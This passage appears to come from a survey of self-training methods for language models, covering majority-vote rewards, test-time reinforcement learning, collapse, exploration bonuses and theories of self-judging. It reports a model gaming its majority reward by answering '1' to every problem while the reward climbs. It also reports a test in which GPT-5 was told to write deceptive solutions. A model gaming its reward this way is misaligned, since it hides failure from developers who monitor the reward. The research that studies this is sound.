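| Reward model | 48.7% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Majority solutions, fine-tuning only | 53.5% | 56.7% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Majority vote, weighted pairs | 61.0% | 63.9% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Known answers | 61.4% | 64.3% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

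After two rounds, training on votes worked almost as well as training on known answers. The vote-based runs trained on extra problems in every round except the first on GSM8K, but the gap in that round was also only 0.4 points, easily small enough to be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. The reward model did worse on GSM8K even though it had been trained on problems from both datasets. Without weighting, the vote-based model reached 62.6% and 18.7% after two rounds, so weighting added about a point on each test.

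Stricter filtering improves the labels but leaves fewer pairs to train on. On MATH, raising the required vote share from 10% to 50% improved the model's accuracy after one round from 15.4% to 17.4%, because the chosen solutions were more often right. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%. Although the labels needed no outside answers, the researchers used held-out problems with known answers to pick the threshold and, on these two datasets, the final checkpoints.

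The share of votes for the leading answer rose in every round, but accuracy soon leveled off. A third round added 0.3 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. The accuracy of an eight-solution vote peaked after the first round, at 71.5% on GSM8K and 25.7% on MATH, and fell to 71.1% and 24.6% after the second. The model was learning to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, so voting added less in later rounds.

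### Rewarding agreement during reinforcement learning

The vote can also supply the reward during training. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy trains on test questions without seeing their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 solutions per question to find the majority answer, then trained on 32 of them. A solution earned 1 if it matched the majority and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO, which subtracts the question's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the question's rewards.

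| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% to 10.0% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9% to 46.7% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain of 27 points on AIME amounts to about eight more correct answers out of 30. The model also improved on mathematics tests other than the one it trained on, so it did more than memorize its majority answers.

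The largest gains may come partly from learning to finish a solution properly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Over the whole test, the base model's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 73.0%. Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 77.9%. The two experiments sampled solutions differently, but the comparison suggests that TTRL gave the base model much of what ordinary instruction tuning provides.

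The trained policy can still beat the starting model's vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-solution accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial 16-solution vote. Repeated voting may account for part of this, since a single sample in the simplified calculation above also becomes more accurate than the first vote by round 2. But that calculation treats every question separately, so a wrong answer that starts ahead always stays ahead. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, so strengthening a method on one problem can help the model solve another it used to get wrong.

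Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why wrong labels did so little damage. At the start of training on AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still produces a correct reward. If the true answer is 7 and the majority answer is 3, a solution that ends in 5 correctly gets zero.

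Reward accuracy is a lenient measure, however. Suppose three of ten solutions say 3, one gives the correct answer, 7, and the other six all give different wrong answers. The most common answer, 3, becomes the label, so six of the ten rewards are correct. But training makes only the three solutions that say 3 more likely, and it penalizes the correct solution as much as the six wrong ones. Reward accuracy can therefore be high even when training favors a wrong answer, and it explains the improvement only if the correct answer wins the vote on enough other questions.

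### What happens when training continues

Collapse here can mean that a policy gives the same answer every time it attempts a particular question, which is harmless if the answer is right. It can also mean that the policy gives the same answer to every question, which earns the full majority reward without solving anything.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed the second kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority reward on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's for all three sets. On two of them, the gains matched those from training on known answers.

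On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training on known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on known answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. The majority reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have concluded that the model was at its best. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

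Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** Known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test.
- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and training used those labels throughout. This was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data. Selecting problems by the starting model's vote share worked too, and required no known answers.

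The success of fixed labels casts some doubt on Zuo and colleagues' view that TTRL works partly because the labels improve along with the model. On DAPO, updating the labels brought no clear benefit and made training less stable. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar advantage for a frozen judge when its initial labels were poor.

Training on a small test set may be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 AIME problems themselves, it soon gave a consistent answer to nearly every problem. All solutions to a problem then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from, and its accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that derive rewards from the model itself. They all eventually collapsed, whatever the settings, but remained useful for training on test questions.

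Even there, the outcome depends on the model. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five models on six benchmarks and reported results from the final checkpoint instead of the best one. Of the 30 runs, 23 ended with a higher score than the starting model, four ended with a lower score and three collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved on every benchmark, so all seven failures came from the other three models. The largest drop with a reported score was on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

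Their own method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. When all samples agree on a question, it also stores their solutions and trains on them again if a later majority gives a different answer. With these changes, the same model ended at 45.3%. Two of the five models still collapsed on AIME 2025, and the method cannot identify a wrong answer that wins by a clear margin.

### Exploration bonuses

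Another way to prevent collapse is to reward the policy for giving rare answers. Developers usually find the strength of this bonus by trial and error. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong it has to be. They model training on one question and ask which distributions of answers are stable, meaning the policy returns to them after a small change.

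They find three regimes for exploration terms that pull the policy toward giving all answers equally often. If the pull is weak, only collapsed policies are stable. If it is strong, only policies that spread their probability over many answers are stable. In between, both can be stable, and the starting point determines which one the policy reaches. Preventing collapse can therefore take less exploration than undoing it. For a majority reward with ten possible answers and 16 samples, the middle range covers pull strengths from about 0.36 to 0.77, assuming one leading answer and nine equally likely others.

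A bonus for rare answers has a simpler threshold. A sample receives $c\,\log(G/N)$ on top of its majority reward, where $G$ is the number of samples, $N$ is the number that share its answer and $c$ is the strength of the bonus. Near collapse, $G-1$ samples agree and one differs. The total rewards are

$$R_{\text{common}} = 1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad R_{\text{rare}} = c\log G$$

The rare answer gets a higher reward than the common one when $c > 1/\log(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of samples. For eight samples, the threshold is 0.514. Below it, the common answer gains probability until it is the only one left.

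GRPO raises the threshold if the developer adds the bonus after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. When seven of eight samples agree, the standard deviation of the majority rewards is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of the common answer but leaves the bonus unchanged. A nearly collapsed policy then needs a $c$ of about 1.55, and one that still gives varied answers needs about 1.4.

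Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its exact probabilities. In collapsed runs, the model settled on the same letter for most questions, much as Shafayat and colleagues' model had settled on the number 1. They then tried groups of 8 to 64 samples and added the bonus before or after the division. Every run collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at 1.18 to 1.25 times the threshold. These results closely matched the prediction, though each setting had only two runs.

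They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write full solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems, with eight samples per problem. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The table shows results after 200 steps, with a bonus of 0.6 added before the division.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Problems collapsed onto one answer | 66% to 79% | 0% to 2% |
| One solution is correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
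| At least one of 32 solutions is correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Solution picked by a separate reward model is correct | 52.6% | 56.9% |

As the theory predicts, adding the same bonus after the division did not prevent collapse. Adding it before the division kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated almost all the improvement in single-solution accuracy, which was 35.4% before training. The last row shows that the preserved answers were of little practical use. When the reward model picked from 32 solutions by the untrained model, it chose a correct one 60.3% of the time, more often than when it picked from solutions by a model trained either way.

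An exploration bonus that treats all answers alike also cannot correct a wrong majority in Hwang and Hwang's model of a single question. They prove that such a bonus preserves the order of the answers, so a wrong answer that starts ahead of the correct one stays ahead. *TTRL-Guard*, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, tries to intervene when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, but its reward still comes from the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by using a tool to check the solutions. The results can overturn a popular wrong answer before training increases its share of the votes.

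## Theories of what self-judging can add

A model that trains only on its own verdicts gets no new evidence, whereas a tool that checks solutions would provide some. Young (2026) describes the resulting puzzle in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* If the model already had information about which answers people prefer, it could have used it to write those answers, and if it lacked that information, its verdicts should be useless as labels.

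Young relates the puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For self-judged training, it gives

$$I(V;\theta_1) \le I(V;\theta_0)$$

where $V$ is what people want, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the model's parameters before and after training, and $I$ measures how much information the parameters contain about $V$. The inequality holds if nothing else that enters the training carries information about $V$. More rounds do not help, because each round works only with what the previous one produced.

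People add some information when they write the grading instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to encode some of their designers' preferences. The wording can matter a lot, as the two rubrics in the Llama 2 70B experiment showed. But a five-point rubric doesn't specify which of two particular answers is better, so the model must supply most of the judgment.

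The inequality also limits only how much information the model contains, not how well the model uses it. The numbers 37 and 43 determine their product, so calculating that it is 1,591 adds no information, but having the answer is still useful. Self-judging could similarly make what the model has learned easier to use when it writes. There are several theories of how this could happen.

### When judging is easier than writing

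A model may recognize good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference as the generation-verification gap. They had a model write many answers to each question and used its own verdicts to decide which ones to keep. The gap is the average quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all the answers. More generally, the verdict gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a weight $w(x,y)$, and

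$$\mathrm{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi), \qquad \pi_w(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')}$$

where $J$ is average quality, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_w$ is the policy after reweighting. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive whenever the judge tends to give better answers more weight, even if it often makes mistakes.

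Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the correct solutions and 50% of the wrong ones. Of 100 solutions, the judge keeps 32 correct and 30 wrong ones, so 51.6% of the kept solutions are correct. The gap is the increase from 40%, or 11.6 points. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides this increase by the largest possible increase. Here that is 11.6 out of 60 points, or 19%.

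Researchers can separate the value of the verdicts from other effects of fine-tuning by measuring the gap before any training. In one experiment, two models gained more from the first round of training than their gaps could explain, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

The researchers tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which had not been instruction-tuned. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models and Llama-2 7B had no positive gap with nearly all judging methods. When the judge reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer mistakes to correct.

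When different models wrote and judged the responses, a more capable judge widened the gap, while a more capable writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a smaller model judged a larger one. This fits the PaLM 2 experiments, where small labelers could help but larger ones usually helped more.

The gap also depended on the task. The table shows accuracy and gap for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions from Natural Questions and on four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

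| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 points | 0.62% | 0.04 points |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 points | 2.09% | −0.07 points |
| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 points | 8.82% | 16.99 points |

Someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't verify it either, so one would expect a gap near zero for trivia. This is consistent with the Llama 2 70B experiment, in which the Natural Questions score fell during the self-labeled rounds. Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models benefited. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku.

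On this account, improvement stops when the judge can no longer pick out the policy's better answers. Song and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters over repeated rounds on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. When the judge used the probability of the word "Correct" instead of written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was almost gone after one round.

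In the self-rewarding experiments on open-ended prompts, models improved for longer, with win rates still rising in the third and fourth rounds. Those results don't contradict the theory, because the experiments didn't measure the gap, and longer answers or a style that the grader scored highly may have contributed to the gains. All of Song and colleagues' tasks have answers that a program can check, so the size of the gap for helpfulness or tone remains uncertain.

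A gap near zero can also mean that the judging method has reached its limit, even though the model could still tell good answers from bad ones in another way. Keeping only answers that passed three kinds of judging raised the gap for Qwen-2 72B to 3.65 points, from 2.51 with the best single method. But Lee and colleagues found that self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and combines their verdicts, lowered their labeler's agreement with humans.

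### Sharpening

Training can also improve a model by making it more likely to give the answer it scores highest. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2024) called this sharpening. In their analysis, as Song and colleagues describe it, an answer's score is the probability the model assigns to it, so the model does not need to write a judgment.

If the reward is the logarithm of this probability, the KL-penalized objective used in preference training has the solution

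$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old policy $\pi$. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The table shows what happens to three possible answers.

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
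| B | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| C | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

If A is correct, accuracy on this question nearly doubles without any new information, but if B is correct, it falls from 30% to less than 2%.

If a fourth answer, D, started with a probability of zero, it would stay there, because no weight can raise it. Real language models give almost every text a tiny probability, but the practical result is the same. If D has a probability of one in a million, the chance of seeing it among eight samples is about 1 in 125,000. A prompted judge has the same limitation, since it can only compare answers that the policy writes. Training on other questions can still make D more likely.

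Sharpening whole solutions can also favor a different answer than majority voting on final answers. Suppose a model writes one wrong solution 40% of the time and two correct solutions 30% of the time each. The correct final answer gets 60% of the votes, so voting would reinforce it. Sharpening by squaring the solutions' probabilities lowers the correct answer's share to 53% after one round and 39% after two, because the wrong solution is the most likely text.

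Sharpening should stop helping when nearly all the probability is on one answer per question. The policy's samples are then nearly identical, and its accuracy equals the share of questions on which its most likely answer was right. Song and colleagues found part of this pattern. Over repeated rounds, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose when they drew a few samples per question but fell when they drew many. The policy was improving on questions it could often solve while losing rare correct answers to other questions.

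The predicted limit on accuracy seems too strict for real models, since test-time reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy well above that of its initial majority vote. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot easily explain that result.

### Mathematical guarantees for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analyzed a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to repeated rounds, again with the log-probability of an answer as its reward. How well a round works depends on how confident the policy is in its most likely answer, $y_t^*(x)$. The paper measures this with a condition number:

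$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$. If its top answer has a probability of 50% on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2, and if that probability is 1%, $\kappa_t$ is 100. Long answers easily produce large values. When every token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and $\kappa_t$ is about 38,000.

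For one round, the paper proves a lower bound on failure, defined as giving the new policy's own top answer a probability of 50% or less. In the worst case, any algorithm that trains on $n$ self-labeled samples fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, a single round cannot work reliably.

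The 50% threshold matters because a model that picks the likeliest token at each step can miss its likeliest answer. Suppose two answers start with "Yes" and have a probability of 30% each, while a single answer starts with "No" and has 40%. The model picks "Yes" first, because the "Yes" answers total 60%, and ends up with a 30% answer instead of the 40% one. This cannot happen when one answer has more than 50% probability.

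After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no more than

$$\frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is now the number of samples per round, $c$ is the lowest probability that any top answer has on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest lead of a top answer over the runner-up, on a logarithmic scale. Only $v_T$ depends on $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

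This happens because each round is a contraction that divides the distance between $\kappa_t$ and a fixed level by about $1+\sqrt{nc}$. With 10,000 samples per round and $c = 0.01$, the factor is 11. If $\kappa_0$ is 64, the sum $u + v_T$ is 18 after one round, 12.4 after two and 10.7 after three, and it approaches 10. The whole bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many samples per round roughly halves it.

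Repeating rounds helps less than the exponential term suggests. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including at the start, $\kappa_0$ can be no larger than $1/c$. So $v_T$ never exceeds $u$, and further rounds can at most halve $u + v_T$. A starting model with very low confidence makes $c$ small, which also raises $u$, and more rounds do not reduce $u$.

The theorem predicts early gains followed by a plateau, with the remaining error depending on the number of samples and the model's lowest confidence. The paper compares this prediction with published self-rewarding results, which showed smaller gains in later rounds. But those experiments mostly used other rewards, such as rubric scores, and measured the quality of answers instead of the policy's confidence, so they test the prediction only loosely.

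A policy that answered "1" to every mathematics problem with complete certainty would have the best possible condition number. The theorem is therefore consistent with Llama-2's decline in the CREAM experiments, and it does not show that a prompted judge tracks human preferences. The main result covers a finite set of possible policies. The paper extends it to linear softmax models, where an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, but leaves full transformers to future work.

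### Values learned in pretraining

Young's own solution to the puzzle is the latent value hypothesis. Pretraining text contains many discussions of what is harmful, fair or helpful, and a model may learn these distinctions but make little use of them when it writes. A written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer, prompts the model to apply them. Training on the resulting verdicts then makes the distinctions influence its writing.

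Young describes this with a linear model. Let $h(x,y)$ be the list of numbers with which a language model internally represents an answer. A direction is a set of weights for adding up these numbers. One direction, $d_{\mathrm{value}}$, measures how good an answer really is, apart from some noise. Another, $d_{\mathrm{write}}$, determines how likely the model is to write it. A third, $d_{\mathrm{judge}}$, determines how the model scores it when prompted with the principle. After DPO on the model's own verdicts, the writing direction becomes

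$$d_{\mathrm{write}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,d_{\mathrm{judge}}$$

A small step of this kind improves the answers if $d_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is positively correlated with $d_{\mathrm{value}}$ across the answers the policy generates. As with the generation-verification gap, the judge only has to be better than chance.

In Young's two-dimensional example, 1 means that a direction matches true values perfectly. The writing direction starts at 0.10, the judging direction is at 0.95, and one round with $\beta = 1$ raises the writing direction to 0.63. If further rounds added the same judging direction, the writing direction would reach 0.78, then 0.84, and eventually approach 0.95. If the judging direction were at −0.80, one round would lower the writing direction from 0.10 to −0.40.

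The hypothesis does not explain its most important step, which is how a prompt selects a direction. Young argues that the writing direction is only weakly related to values because most pretraining text has little to do with them, but assumes that a well-written principle activates nearly the right judging direction. A principle can also have unintended effects. In Young's example, asking a model not to be "preachy" might favor less safe answers.

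Young ran no new experiments but cites earlier research on refusals. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 chat models, a single direction controlled whether the model refused a request, and that this direction already existed in base models before safety training. This supports the idea that pretraining encodes some distinctions related to values, but it does not show that self-judging works by retrieving them.

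The hypothesis also implies a limit on how much self-judging can add. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between true quality and the best estimate of it that can be made from the model's representations. A judge that uses this estimate to pick the better of two answers achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect judge would. With $\rho = 0.8$, it misses a fifth of the possible improvement. Young expects larger models to have a higher $\rho$ and therefore a higher limit.

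As evidence, Young cites the finding that larger PaLM 2 labelers agreed with humans more often. But agreement doesn't measure the quality of the trained policy, which is what the ceiling concerns. In the distilled-feedback experiment, policies trained with the smallest and largest labelers had the same length-corrected win rate. The online DPO experiments support the prediction better, since larger labelers produced clearly better policies.

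If the principle keeps activating the same judging direction, repeated rounds should improve the policy until it reaches the ceiling and then plateaus. If training changes the direction, later rounds may make the policy worse. Zhu and colleagues' experiments fit the second case, since a judge that changed along with the policy did far more harm than a frozen one when many initial labels were wrong. This support is indirect because the experiments did not measure the directions in Young's model.

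The linear model works only for qualities where more is always better. Young notes that it fails for formality or level of detail, where the best amount is in the middle. Answer length is similar. A judge that correctly prefers more detail in short answers can keep rewarding the policy for adding detail after the answers have become too long, which may have happened in the Llama 2 70B experiment.

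Self-judging is also likely to fail for norms that pretraining data barely covers, such as those of some cultures or those that emerged after the data was collected. Young recommends human feedback for these cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many systems combine AI labels with some human supervision.

### Coherence across questions

A model's answers to different questions can also be evidence about one another. If several answers fit one rule and another answer contradicts that rule, the contradictory answer is more likely to be wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that use this kind of evidence.

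They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi = \sum_{n=1}^{m} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{n-1})$$

where $a_n$ is the answer to question $n$, $m$ is the number of questions, and $P$ is the probability that a pretrained model gives to this answer after seeing the earlier questions and answers. Answers that make one another predictable have higher coherence. Without the minus sign, $\chi$ is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set, so more coherent sets have shorter descriptions.

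In the researchers' example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately can give mustard and ketchup, with a coherence of −2.51, compared with −1.74 for mayonnaise on both. Sharpening each answer separately could therefore miss the more coherent combination.

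To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues start with one answer per question. They repeatedly pick a question and have the model answer it again with the other current answers in its prompt. They show that debate between two copies of a model is a special case of this procedure. Internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that predict one another, is closely related. Qiu and colleagues do not analyze self-rewarding loops with a rubric judge.

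The information comes from pretraining, so the theory does not violate the data processing inequality. Its guarantees also involve labeled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a set of answers' accuracy on all questions differs from its accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen labeled ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labeled questions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 23 percentage points for answers that take 50 bits to describe and 11 points for answers that take 10 bits. Without labeled questions, the formula gives no guarantee. The researchers conjecture that pretraining data can replace the labels, but have not proved it.

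They prove that, among methods that favor short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring coherence with a model as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They consider a pretrained model the best available choice. They point out that a better guarantee does not mean better results in practice, and they have not compared their method with other ways of favoring simple answers.

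In a small test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K problems over 40 rounds, with its parameters unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came around round 20, although selecting the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the peak. On 200 separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The model generated half of its new answers from the original prompt instead of the current answers, to prevent occasional collapse.

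Another test suggests that comparing answers can reveal incorrect ones that judging them separately misses. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to mathematics problems and, when instructed, convincing but incorrect ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much related solutions helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. It is unclear whether this would work for mistakes a model makes without being told to deceive.

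The theory predicts that improvement will stop when the answers fit together as well as the pretrained model can recognize. Further rounds can do harm, and after many of them the researchers sometimes saw unnatural text that still scored well on automatic benchmarks. They recommend stopping early, which requires some outside measure of quality. The GSM8K test is consistent with a limit, but they suspect that prompt length and the constraints of learning from examples in the prompt also contributed.
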